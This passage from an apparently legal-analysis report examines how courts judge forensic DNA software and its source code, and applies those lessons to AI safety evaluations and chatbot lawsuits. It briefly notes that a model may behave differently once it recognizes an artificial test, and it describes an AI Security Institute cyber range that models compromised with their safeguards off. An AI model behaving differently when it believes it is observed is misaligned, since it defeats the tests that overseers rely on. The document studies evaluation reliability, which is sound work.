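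This objection is usually weaker when a test finds harmful behavior, since a model that behaves badly when it recognizes a test may well do so elsewhere. But a model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and do something it would refuse to do if it took the situation to be real. An evaluator can look for either effect by giving the model the same requests in realistic and artificial settings and comparing the answers.

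### A break-in with the safeguards off

A cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much can depend on the exact claim. The institute published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. This one imitated a company's hardened network, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute reported that the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

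The result is strong evidence that the models can carry out a long and difficult attack under those conditions. The institute observed the capability directly, so a critic cannot dismiss the tasks as only a substitute for hacking. The missing safeguards do not weaken the evidence of what the underlying models can do, and testing without them might even be appropriate for a dispute about stolen models.

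But the result cannot prove that a customer could use the public product for the same attack, because the institute tested the models with safeguards switched off. It also doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders and could shut them out. Without a run from the intended starting point, nobody can tell from this result alone how much the accidental extra access helped. An expert would stay within Rule 702(d) by describing the test conditions and claiming only what the models did under them, but would exceed it by testifying that the models could break into any company.

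### The update and the missing conversations

In the invented chatbot case, the developer tested its chatbot before an update, and the injury happened after it. A judge who reasoned like Curiel would ask for evidence that the update did not matter. If the developer kept both versions, it can provide some by sending the same 520 prompts to the updated one. If that test also produced no harmful responses, it would be good evidence that the update had not greatly increased the chatbot's harm rate on those prompts. The update could still have changed how the chatbot handles other requests.

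The claimant also has to connect the version of the chatbot it tested to the one that injured the user. Its recorded conversations are closer to ordinary use than a list of prompts, but they are hard to replay realistically because each message after the first responds to the chatbot's last answer. If the chatbot now answers the first message differently, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense, and the rest of the exchange may be one no user would have written.

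The mix of conversations matters too. Suppose 500 of the claimant's 1,000 recordings are long and produced 12 of the 14 flagged answers, and the other 500 are short and produced two. The flag rate is then 2.4 percent for long conversations and 0.4 percent for short ones. If only a tenth of ordinary conversations are long, the rate in ordinary use is

$$0.1 \times 2.4\% + 0.9 \times 0.4\% = 0.6\%$$

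This is less than half the 1.4 percent the claimant reported. The claimant can make this correction because its sample includes both long and short conversations. If the developer's 520 prompts were all single questions, the developer has no measurement of long conversations for the formula. Even if its chatbot never failed in short conversations, a 2.4 percent failure rate in long ones would mean 24 harmful answers in every 10,000 conversations.

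## Peer review, technical standards and the relevant scientific community

The remaining Daubert factors are peer review, standards and general acceptance. They concern other people's opinion of a method, which helps a judge who cannot assess the science alone. How much their opinion helps depends on who those people are and what they checked.

In peer review, a journal asks other scientists to judge whether a paper's work supports its conclusions before publishing it, but these reviewers rarely repeat the work. In independent replication, people outside the original team repeat the work or test the same claim in their own way, which may never happen even after a journal publishes a test. Compliance with a standard means following a published set of requirements, which may not include a minimum for accuracy. General acceptance means that most scientists in the field consider the method sound.

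### When developers write the studies

The government cited 42 validation studies of TrueAllele in *Anderson*, but only eight had been peer reviewed. Perlin, whose company sells the program, had helped write seven of those. Bove thought his authorship mattered little, because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the papers and the defense could have questioned Perlin about his role at trial.

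Reviewers can catch a badly designed test but cannot see tests that a developer ran and never submitted. Journals also prefer new findings. In a written statement for a New Jersey case, Coble explained that tests of later versions of STRmix no longer counted as novel once a journal had published the first validation.

The court in that case, *State v. Caneiro*, examined developers' studies in much more detail. Prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of his brother's family in November 2018, and two laboratories had analyzed DNA evidence with STRmix. Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) admitted the results after twelve days of testimony and argument. A jury convicted Caneiro in February 2026, as Yates (2026) reported in *Man found guilty of killing his brother and his brother's entire family*.

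Lemieux counted more than a hundred peer-reviewed articles related to STRmix. Of these, 95 had at least one of the program's main developers (John Buckleton, Jo-Anne Bright and Duncan Taylor) as an author. In the public defender's brief, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Lerer (2025) reviewed a similar list of 101 articles and found 16 by people who had not helped develop STRmix. Ten of the 16 did not specifically address its reliability. Lerer also set aside a master's thesis, a reanalysis of old data, an article with little information about reliability, and articles by laboratories that used the program. That left one independent study, by Sarah Riman and colleagues, of a version of STRmix that neither laboratory had used in the case.

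The error rates that Lerer quotes do not suggest that developers hid bad results. Riman's team reported false positives in 1.35 percent of comparisons and false negatives in about 2 percent. An FBI study co-written by STRmix developers reported 0.1 percent and 6.1 percent, respectively. For mixtures of four people, the false-positive rate was 2.8 percent in Riman's independent study and 4 percent in the FBI's. The FBI study had higher error rates on two of these three measures, but the samples differed, so the figures cannot show whether the developers' involvement affected the results.

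The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office responded to the complaint about independence by asking, "If not them, then who?" Validation data take a long time to examine. Inman, who testified for the defense, estimated that the New Jersey State Police had spent thousands of hours validating STRmix. He would have needed another six to eight months to evaluate data from the other laboratory, a private company called Bode.

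Lemieux regarded the laboratories' own tests as independent. He compared their analysts to office workers who are given new software by their employer and gain nothing by pretending that it works. The comparison understates the laboratories' interest, because a laboratory that has already reported STRmix results in criminal cases would have a serious problem if the program proved unreliable. But laboratories make their own mixtures from different people's DNA, so their tests add evidence that the developers did not produce.

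A 2024 study by Boodoosingh and colleagues, which no STRmix developer helped write, came closer to replication. The researchers analyzed one laboratory's DNA data with another laboratory's settings. When the ratio was above 50, fewer than 0.05 percent of the results would have led to a different or misleading conclusion. This is good evidence that the settings matter little, but it cannot rule out a fault in the code, which would have affected the results under both sets of settings.

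### One office as developer, tester and user

Some courts have been stricter when the same organization develops, validates and uses a program. New York City's medical examiner's office did all three with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and no other laboratory used it. In *People v. Collins* (2015), a Brooklyn trial judge heard experts from both sides and excluded FST results under *Frye*, finding that the scientific community had not generally accepted the program.

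New York's highest court considered the same program in *People v. Williams* (2020), which is unrelated to the California case about Bullet. It held that the trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a *Frye* hearing. In the court's view, the office's own validation and a state oversight panel's approval could not replace review by scientists with no professional interest in the program. The court still upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless.

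Also in 2020, a federal appeals court in New York accepted FST in *United States v. Jones*, although only one laboratory had used it. New Jersey's appeals court took the stricter view in *State v. Rochat* (2022). It reversed a murder conviction because prosecutors had not shown general acceptance of FST or of the office's technique for testing tiny samples.

The stricter courts had the better argument on independence. When every scientist who has worked with a program belongs to the office that built it, their agreement adds little to the office's own opinion. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who inspected FST's code for another case, testified that he had found an undisclosed change that made the program behave differently from the originally validated version. This objection applies less to STRmix and TrueAllele because many organizations use them.

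### What the standards require

In *Anderson*, Bove relied on two documents written for programs like TrueAllele. SWGDAM, an FBI-associated group of laboratory scientists, issued guidelines in 2015, and two American standards bodies jointly issued ANSI/ASB Standard 018 in 2020. TrueAllele's developer supplied its own summary of how the program complied with the 2020 standard. Anderson disputed parts of the summary, and Bove said that cross-examination could have dealt with the disagreement.

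The experts in *Caneiro* discussed these and several others.

| Document | What it asks for | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| SWGDAM guidelines (2015) | Tests of the program in general and in each laboratory, to find its limits with different amounts and proportions of DNA | In practice, laboratories that want federal funding or access to the national DNA database |
| ANSI/ASB 018 (2020) | Tests on samples with known contributors that represent the laboratory's casework, within the range covered by the program's general validation | Laboratories accredited to it |
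| Recommendations of the International Society for Forensic Genetics (2016) | Tests with true contributors and with people who did not contribute, plus documentation of each version | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) | Competent general practice and record-keeping in any testing laboratory | Laboratories accredited to it |
| IEEE 1012 (2016) | Checks that software meets written requirements and its users' needs, with independent testers for the most critical systems | Nobody in forensic science |

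None of the DNA documents sets a minimum accuracy. Under the ANSI/ASB standard, each laboratory's technical leader decides whether the results are good enough. NIST has pointed out that auditors check whether a laboratory did a required type of study, not how well the method performed. Lerer compared this to a driving test that learners must take but need not pass. Evidence of compliance therefore shows only that test results exist, so a judge still has to look at them.

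The ANSI/ASB standard does provide for some checks of the exact ratio. In simple cases, such as one person's DNA or certain two-person mixtures, someone can calculate the expected ratio by hand or with another program and compare it with the output of the program being tested.

### The argument for independent checks of the code

Caneiro's lawyers argued that no number of DNA tests could show that the software was reliable. They relied on software engineers' distinction between verification, which checks that a program does what its written requirements specify, and validation, which checks that it serves its users' needs. (Forensic scientists use "validation" differently, for tests on known samples.) Lerer gave the example of a suspension bridge that would pass verification because it matches its blueprint perfectly, but fail validation because it blocks tall boats and the river needed a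 drawbridge.

The argument had six steps:

1. STRmix is software as well as a method of interpreting DNA, so its mathematics could be right and the program still wrong.
2. Faults are common and hard to find, even in expensive software that many people have tested.
3. Software engineers therefore consider a program reliable only after verification and validation.
4. A program is safety-critical if its failure could cost someone their life or liberty, and a wrong DNA result could do that.
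5. People independent of the developers must verify and validate safety-critical software.
6. Nobody independent had done this for either version of STRmix in the case, so the state had not proved the program reliable.

For the second step, Lerer cited the Therac-25, a machine that gave six cancer patients radiation overdoses, partly because its operators could not understand its error messages. The IEEE, the engineers' organization that publishes the 1012 standard, supported the fourth and fifth steps. In a 2021 comment on NIST's draft review, it put DNA-mixture software in its most critical class and called for independent verification and validation.

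Three software experts testified that STRmix fell short. Its developers had built it without a requirements document and wrote one only after Adams criticized them for not having one. The experts could not trace the tests to particular requirements. ESR, the New Zealand institute that sells STRmix, had helped develop the program and also tested it.

Lerer gave five reasons why it was not enough that laboratories had already run STRmix on thousands of mixtures from known people. Such tests may use only a small part of the code. Software can also fail abruptly. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can lift 10, but the program that manages the boats it lifts may fail when a boat is red or its owner has a long name. There is no true likelihood ratio to compare the output with, so a test can show that STRmix correctly favored including someone, but not whether the figure should have been 10,000 or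 50,000. Nobody can repeat all the program's calculations by hand. Finally, most of the testers had either developed STRmix or wanted to use it.

The objection that a ratio can be plausible but wrong is the hardest to answer. The mathematical limit on how often non-contributors get high ratios offers a partial check. If many more than one in 10,000 non-contributors got a ratio of 10,000 or more, the program would be overstating the evidence. Lerer objected that the limit assumes the model works well, but comparing the limit with actual counts can expose a model that does not. The comparison could still miss a fault that affects only a few unusual samples.

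### Why the judge admitted STRmix

The prosecution mainly answered that STRmix works. Buckleton testified to more than 9 billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to the mixture, and said he had no evidence that the program had ever falsely included someone with a large ratio.

Lemieux agreed with the defense that computer science was relevant alongside forensic DNA analysis, following *State v. Pickett*, an earlier New Jersey appeal about TrueAllele. But he considered only the parts of software engineering that bear on how code runs and what it produces. He found the relevant standards in the forensic geneticists' 2016 recommendations, which adapt software practice to their field. Under these recommendations, developers should disclose the method so that others can reproduce it, test and document each version, and report faults and fixes.

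Lemieux then rejected the claim that STRmix is safety-critical. When brakes fail, the car may crash before anyone can intervene, whereas the defense can cross-examine the expert who presents a likelihood ratio to the jury. He also found no evidence that anyone had ever regulated STRmix as a safety-critical system.

This distinction works only if someone in the courtroom can notice the error. Cross-examination can reveal that an analyst assumed the wrong number of contributors, but it is little help against a coding fault that turns 10,000 into 50,000, because neither the expert nor the lawyer would know about it.

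Lemieux also wrote that verification has nothing to do with whether a program works reliably, because it only shows that the developers built what the customer ordered. That definition is closer to what engineers mean by validation. Verification includes checking that the code carries out the intended calculation, and a program that fails this check may well produce wrong ratios.

His objection to how much the defense demanded was stronger. Adams had testified that a developer gets no partial credit under the IEEE standard, and the defense experts wanted requirements written before the code. On that view, even perfect test results could not make up for STRmix not having been developed that way. Yet Paul Martin, another defense expert, agreed that the standard was not mandatory for such a program and called the code "quite good". The defense had reviewed the code of both versions and found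 no bugs, though Adams had only three days and Martin did not attempt a thorough search.

Lemieux also answered the point about hand calculation. STRmix writes out the steps of its calculations, and a California criminologist had found three coding errors by working through them. He added that if any unusual input might trigger a fault, running many varied samples could reveal faults that someone reading the code would miss.

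The errors found so far support both sides. Outsiders can detect faults in STRmix, but its developers released versions containing them. One fault affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia, and led to new likelihood ratios in 24. The developers said the changes were minor and were made before the cases reached court.

Admitting the results was reasonable on this record. Most of the samples Bode tested had only two contributors, well within the range laboratories had tested, and the defense had not connected any fault to those samples. The lack of independent verification would be a stronger objection for a complicated mixture, because there are fewer ways to notice a wrong ratio.

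### Whose acceptance counts

A year later, Bove left software engineers out of the relevant community. Anderson's experts had testified that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification, and cited an earlier case in which the community was forensic geneticists. He took no position on the technical merit of applying the IEEE's standards, but held that the argument for them was not a legal basis for excluding the evidence.

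Bove worried that the defense's rule would have no limit, since scientists in many fields use software. One possible limit is to consult software engineers only when a program draws a conclusion that nobody can readily check in another way. The rule would then cover a program that separates the DNA of four people, but not one that averages ten measurements.

The choice of community can decide the outcome. The people who use a method every day know it best, but they also have the most to lose if it fails. In 1923, the *Frye* court asked whether physiologists and psychologists accepted the lie detector. If it had asked lie-detector examiners, they would probably have said the technique was sound.

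Bove inferred TrueAllele's acceptance largely from its use. Perlin had testified that about 400 organizations had used it over more than 25 years, including more than 250 criminal defense teams, and that American courts had ruled it admissible in 37 cases. Use by defense teams is good evidence of acceptance, because they had no reason to favor a tool that prosecutors also use. The 37 rulings are weaker evidence, because judges often rely on one another's decisions and on the same studies. Lemieux also counted rulings from other states, as New Jersey precedent allows, though the *Pickett* court had warned against building a "house of cards" from such authority.

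### Who could vouch for an AI evaluation?

Like New York's medical examiner's office, a developer that publishes its own evaluations in a system card builds the product, chooses the tests and reports the results. Journals do not normally peer-review system cards. A court will therefore want to know whether anyone else has checked the work, and how independent those reviewers were.

The IEEE standard distinguishes three kinds of independence that also apply to AI evaluators. Technical independence means the testers did not help build the system. Managerial independence means the developer does not control what they test and report, and financial independence means it does not control their budget. An outside firm hired by the developer may have only technical independence, depending on its contract. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can have all three, but it may still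 need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards. A claimant's expert is independent of the developer but not of the claimant, who pays for the work.

Compliance with a standard will need the same scrutiny as in the DNA cases. A popular benchmark may look like a standard because many developers report results on it. Its wide use makes results easier to compare, but does not show that a system with a given score is safe enough. If a developer also wrote the benchmark, it chose the test used to judge its own system. An expert who cites a formal standard for AI testing should be able to tell the judge whether the standard requires testing the scorer on answers with known labels, and whether it sets a minimum passing score.

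It is also unclear which scientists would have to accept an AI evaluation. On Bove's approach, a judge would probably ask people who evaluate AI models. Some of them work for developers, and a practice can spread in a new field before anyone has tested it thoroughly. For example, AI models are convenient to use as scorers, but they miss some kinds of harmful answer. An evaluator might reasonably use such a scorer to compare two versions of a chatbot without accepting its scores as proof of how often either version causes harm.

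AI evaluations combine several kinds of expertise, so Lemieux's approach suits them better. Statisticians can assess whether the number of prompts supports the claimed harm rate, doctors whether medical answers are dangerous, and software engineers whether the testing program recorded the answers correctly. A judge could listen to each group on its own subject without giving any of them a veto over the rest.

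### A missing score recorded as safe

Suppose that neither side's evaluation in the invented chatbot case has been peer reviewed or independently replicated. A federal judge who followed Bove could leave that to cross-examination if the tests were otherwise sound. In a state that uses *Frye*, each side would have to show that the relevant scientists accept its method, and under the reasoning in *Williams* the developer's own approval would count for little.

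The software engineers' concern applies here too. Suppose the developer's testing program recorded an answer as harmless whenever the scorer failed to return a result, perhaps because a connection timed out. The result of zero in 520 might then be partly due to failures of the test. To check, the developer could add 20 answers already known to be harmful and run the scoring again. If the scorer normally catches 80 percent of harmful answers, it should flag about 16 of them. If it flagged none, the developer would have reason to examine the testing program first.

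The check could miss a fault even if the result were 16. Suppose the testing program also cut off every answer after 1,000 words, and the harmful advice usually came near the end of long answers. If the 20 added answers were all short, the check would go well but miss this fault, just as a test with no red boats would miss the fault in the boat program. Someone who had read the code would know to include long answers.

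Independent replication would be much easier than for DNA software, because nobody would have to prepare mixtures in a laboratory. If the developer had kept both versions of the chatbot, an outside evaluator could run the 520 prompts and the 1,000 recorded conversations through each and have people check the scoring. The two sides could share the cost so that the evaluator didn't depend on either.

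## Access to source code, models and logs

Anyone who wants to check a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, for faults usually has to get it from the developer, and developers often refuse. Many companies treat source code as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant information from the other in a process called discovery, and a judge rules on any refusal. The judge can also issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material but bars them from using it outside the case.

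### The arguments for and against disclosure

The argument for disclosure starts from the point Caneiro's lawyers made about STRmix, that a program can be wrong even when its mathematics is right, and that tests on known samples may miss the error, especially if it entered the code after the tests. The developer's assurance is not enough because the developer has money at stake, and nobody else can point to an error in code they have never seen. A court should therefore let the defendant's expert read the code before relying on the program's output.

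Opponents of disclosure reply that a program should be judged by whether it gives good answers, which anyone can check by running it on samples from known people. The developer has published the method, they argue, so other scientists can criticize the mathematics without the code. The code is a trade secret, and a competitor who obtained it could copy years of work. They conclude that disclosure would seriously harm the developer and add little to what tests already show, so a court should order it only if the defendant proves a specific need.

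Both sides accept that software contains errors, but they disagree about whether tests would find the ones that matter and who has to prove it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the circular problem that arises if the burden falls on the party without the code. That party needs more information to justify its request, but the developer need not supply that information until the request is justified.

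### Why most courts refused

This dispute arose over breath-testing machines before it arose over DNA. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered Draeger to disclose the source code of its Alcotest machine. Outside reviewers found significant errors in the code, as the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey recounted in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

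Most courts that considered TrueAllele did not require access to its source code. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that scientists can validate a computerized process without seeing its code, and it cited two published studies of TrueAllele. It did not mention that Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had helped write both. The court also said that nobody could market the program if it were available for free, but an expert who reads code under a protective order does not get a free copy to use or sell.

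In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, and an appeals court reversed the order. The defense had shown in a sworn declaration that it understood TrueAllele's method. The appeals court took this, along with the program's patents and published articles, as a sign that the defense did not need the code. Cen and colleagues object that a description of a method fits many programs, including some with errors.

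Nebraska's Supreme Court applied Daubert in *State v. Simmer* (2019) and held that a court can find TrueAllele reliable without independent testing of its code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the defendant also invoked his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. New York's highest court answered that people set TrueAllele's parameters and review its results, so he could exercise that right by cross-examining Perlin. Judge Rivera disagreed with this reasoning, quoting Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't."

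Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

| Test for admitting scientific evidence | Refused | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Frye | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's *Harper* test, which resembles Frye | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's *Spencer* test, a hybrid | 2 | 1 |
| Daubert, in state courts | 3 | 0 |
| Daubert, in federal courts | 0 | 1 |

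The survey does not include *Anderson*, which would bring the count to 22 of 25. Cen and colleagues conclude that the legal test makes little difference to disclosure, but four Daubert cases are too few to settle that. Daubert might still lead to more disclosure, because it names testability and error rate as factors.

Many of the later courts relied on *Foley*, so the 21 refusals are not independent judgments. Some courts also decided without much evidence. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, the company's own list of rulings, covers 24 state cases, and in eight of them the court held no hearing with testimony about the code. The latest refusal on the list came from a Georgia trial court in February 2026. According to the list, the defense easily won one of the orders for disclosure, in Virginia, because nobody had filed a motion to block the request.

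A judge who doubts secret software can also exclude its results. *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* (Murphy, 2024), a law student's article arguing against TrueAllele, reports that trial courts in Maryland and Louisiana have excluded evidence from the program. It also reports that as late as 2019, Perlin said he had shown the code to only one other person.

### Why New Jersey ordered disclosure

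In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. Conventional DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. TrueAllele linked him to the revolver as well.

No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecution had to show general acceptance under Frye. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed and tested it.

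Cybergenetics offered to let the defense expert read the code on a supplied computer, under supervision, taking notes only by hand. Any breach of these terms would trigger an automatic $1 million penalty, and the prosecution wanted the defense to carry $3 million of insurance. Adams, again the defense's expert, objected that he could not examine the program rigorously without running it. Perlin himself had said that the code had about 170,000 lines, and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years.

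The trial judge refused to order anything more, but the Appellate Division reversed in February 2021. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the trade secret; and anything else particular to the case. A request can fail under these factors. A year earlier, the same court had overturned an order to produce the algorithms of a ballistics-imaging program because nothing in the record showed that the defense needed them. Pickett, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration in which Adams explained what he wanted to examine and why.

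But the court treated the faults that reviewers had found in FST and STRmix as reason enough to examine TrueAllele, without asking Pickett to identify a fault in TrueAllele itself. Evidence about similar programs can therefore justify access to a secret one, which lets a defendant avoid the problem that Cen and colleagues describe.

The court also thought that a protective order could address the company's concerns. The model protective order used by a federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the country's largest patent disputes, lets experts print portions of code and has no automatic fine. Pickett's lawyers had proposed barring any expert with a stake in a competing product and having the courts punish violations.

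Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, argue that the usual reasons for protecting trade secrets hardly apply to court-ordered disclosure of forensic software. One reason is to deter theft, but disclosure by court order is not theft. The other is to stop competitors from profiting from someone else's investment, but forensic software sells in large part because courts have admitted it before, and a copycat would have no such record. They add that the main customers, police and crime laboratories, gain more directly from solving cases than from avoiding wrongful convictions, so they may not demand much scrutiny of the software. Bills introduced in Congress in 2019 and 2021 would have stopped developers from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants.

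Their argument is persuasive for disclosure to one expert under an enforceable order. It is weaker if many courts order disclosure, because each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and Perlin counted at least ten other groups with similar software.

### What the defense received in *Anderson*

In 2022, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania let defense experts in *United States v. Ellis* read TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. One of those experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, whose own request for the code failed.

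Anderson's lawyers had the DNA profiles, the computer running TrueAllele, the log of code changes, the program's algorithm, and test records for its two main parts. Those parts are the server, which separates mixtures, and the interface, which calculates and displays the ratios. Bove held that the testability factor required no further disclosure, and he refused to authorize a "fishing expedition" through the source code.

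Bove pointed out that other rules already require prosecutors to share information, including any evidence that favors the defense. He described those rules as covering what the prosecution team possesses, but did not say whether that team includes a private company that keeps its code secret. The rules may therefore not help a defendant in Anderson's position.

He also described source code as merely the words and syntax that implement an algorithm the defense already had. He thereby assumed that the code implements the algorithm correctly, which is what the defense was questioning.

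He was more convincing about the expert from *Ellis*, who had seen the code but named no fault in it at Anderson's hearing. If the protective order in *Ellis* was keeping the expert silent, Anderson could have asked the judge in that case to relax it, but Anderson did not. The expert had wanted more access in *Ellis* than he got, so his silence is only weak evidence that the code is sound. But when a defendant's expert has already read the code, a judge could fairly expect the defendant to say what a second review might find.

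### What reviewers found in FST and STRmix

New York City's medical examiner's office resisted disclosing FST's source code until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. Adams found that the code had been changed to drop a locus from the calculation when the population frequencies of alleles at that locus added up to more than 0.97. The program did not notify its users when it did this, and the office had not described the step in its publications or validation records.

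The rule had an apparent reason. If the peaks at a locus include nearly every common allele, almost anyone could have contributed, and the locus provides little evidence about most people. But it may provide strong evidence about someone with a rare allele. Suppose, to simplify, that the alleles visible at a locus make up 97 percent of those in the population, that the known contributors already account for every peak, and that no allele can drop out. A random person has two visible alleles with probability 0.97², or 0.94. The likelihood ratio at this locus is therefore 1 / 0.94, or 1.06, for a suspect with two visible alleles, and zero for a suspect with an allele that is not visible.

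Dropping the locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. The prosecution's ratio against the first suspect would fall by 6 percent, and the second suspect would lose proof of innocence. Real programs allow for dropout, so the second suspect's ratio would be small instead of zero, but the imbalance would remain. This imbalance is consistent with the Appellate Division's statement that the hidden step overstated the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST, which it had used in thousands of prosecutions.

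FST had passed validation studies, but the office may have added the step after a study, in which case the tests had covered a different program. FST's passing therefore does not establish that tests cannot replace code review. Repeating the tests on the new version might have exposed the change. An outsider with a copy of FST could also have altered the data at one locus and noticed that the result stayed the same, but only if they thought to try a locus above the limit.

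The evidence from STRmix is less clear than the court suggested. Early in its opinion, the court wrote that analysts discovered coding errors after a court order forced STRmix's developers to reveal the code, but some fifty pages later it accepted that testing had revealed the errors first. It also described the output in the sixty Queensland cases as false, though a footnote cites a newspaper report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. That report fits the developers' description of the changes as minor. Adams said that in 2015 he had found other potential problems, which he could have learned about only from the code.

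The evidence supports both testing a program and reading its code. Running the program on varied data can reveal coding faults, as it did for STRmix, and reading the code can reveal steps that nobody knew to test for. The case for reading the code is strongest when the developer has changed the program since the last validation or cannot show what it changed. One group supporting Pickett argued that this applied to his case, because the version of TrueAllele used against him was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

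### Scores that nobody can recalculate

*State v. Loomis* (2016) raised the same problem for a program that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program weighted the facts about him. Wisconsin's Supreme Court disagreed, because he could check those facts and the resulting scores, and earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But it required future reports to state that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. This warning may make a judge more cautious,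 but it does not help a defendant find out whether the program weighted the facts about him badly.

A federal judge in Texas took a different approach in 2017. Houston's school district had used secret software to score teachers by their students' test results, and had dismissed some teachers partly because of their scores. The judge declined to order disclosure of the software company's secrets. He wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

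The Houston case also shows the limits of access to source code. The teachers' expert saw some of it under a protective order but still could not reproduce any of the scores. The software calculated all the scores together, so each one depended on data about every other teacher and student.

### Why a chatbot's code explains little

Reading the code explains even less about a large language model, because most of it performs the same arithmetic whatever the user asks. The model's answers depend mainly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. No programmer chose them individually, and nobody can reliably predict an answer by reading them. The code around the model can still matter a great deal, for example if it filters dangerous answers or records the results of an evaluation.

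A party to a lawsuit about a chatbot may therefore need other kinds of access.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (sending prompts and reading the answers) | How the tested version responds | How often users send such prompts |
| Weights | How the model responds, without relying on the developer to run it | How the product behaves with its filters and instructions |
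| Training data | What the model could have learned from | How it responds to a given prompt |
| Evaluation transcripts | Whether the scorer judged each answer correctly | Anything the developer did not test |
| User logs | What happened in ordinary use | Conversations that the developer deleted |

Cen and colleagues say that litigants also need computing power, technical tools and expertise, which developers have in abundance and their opponents often lack. A claimant who received a large model's weights but could not afford the hardware to run them would gain little.

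Evaluation records can be hard to obtain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. He asked for the data Workday had used to check a tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no evaluation data existed, although its own fact sheet said it had tested the tool statistically for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted this answer. Workday also withheld internal audits on the ground that its lawyers had directed them, and the judge asked for further arguments on that point. A chatbot developer could make the same claim about safety tests that its lawyers commissioned, and a claimant might then see only the results the company chose to publish in its system card.

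Evidence can also be lost through delay. Developers often replace models, and an old version may be expensive or impossible to run once the company has dismantled the system that served it. Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets from one of its processing tools every day, so they were gone when visa applicants asked how the tool had presented their files to the officer. A Canadian judge said the daily deletion might not be best practice but ordered no change. American courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, for example through an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt that party.

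### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and their dispute over ChatGPT's records has involved most of these problems. The publishers wanted to know which articles OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT reproduced them.

OpenAI let the publishers search its training data only on computers that it controlled. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the search, their programs and results disappeared from one of the computers. OpenAI recovered much of the lost data, but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace their articles. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the system.

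The publishers also learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of ChatGPT's output. In May 2025, a judge ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise delete, including those from conversations users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. The general duty ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving output connected with the publishers' websites. Cen and colleagues report that in December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs.

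In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly withholding datasets and logs, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also accused the company of deleting conversations and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

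The order for logs shows that a court can balance privacy against the need for evidence by requiring an anonymized sample instead of a company's whole archive. Twenty million conversations are still enough to study very rare events. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article and the sample were representative, it would contain about 20 examples.

### Trading one kind of access for another

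The parties in the *Times* case eventually agreed that OpenAI would search the training data for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. The publishers could then learn what was in the data without receiving all of it, though the search would miss paraphrases.

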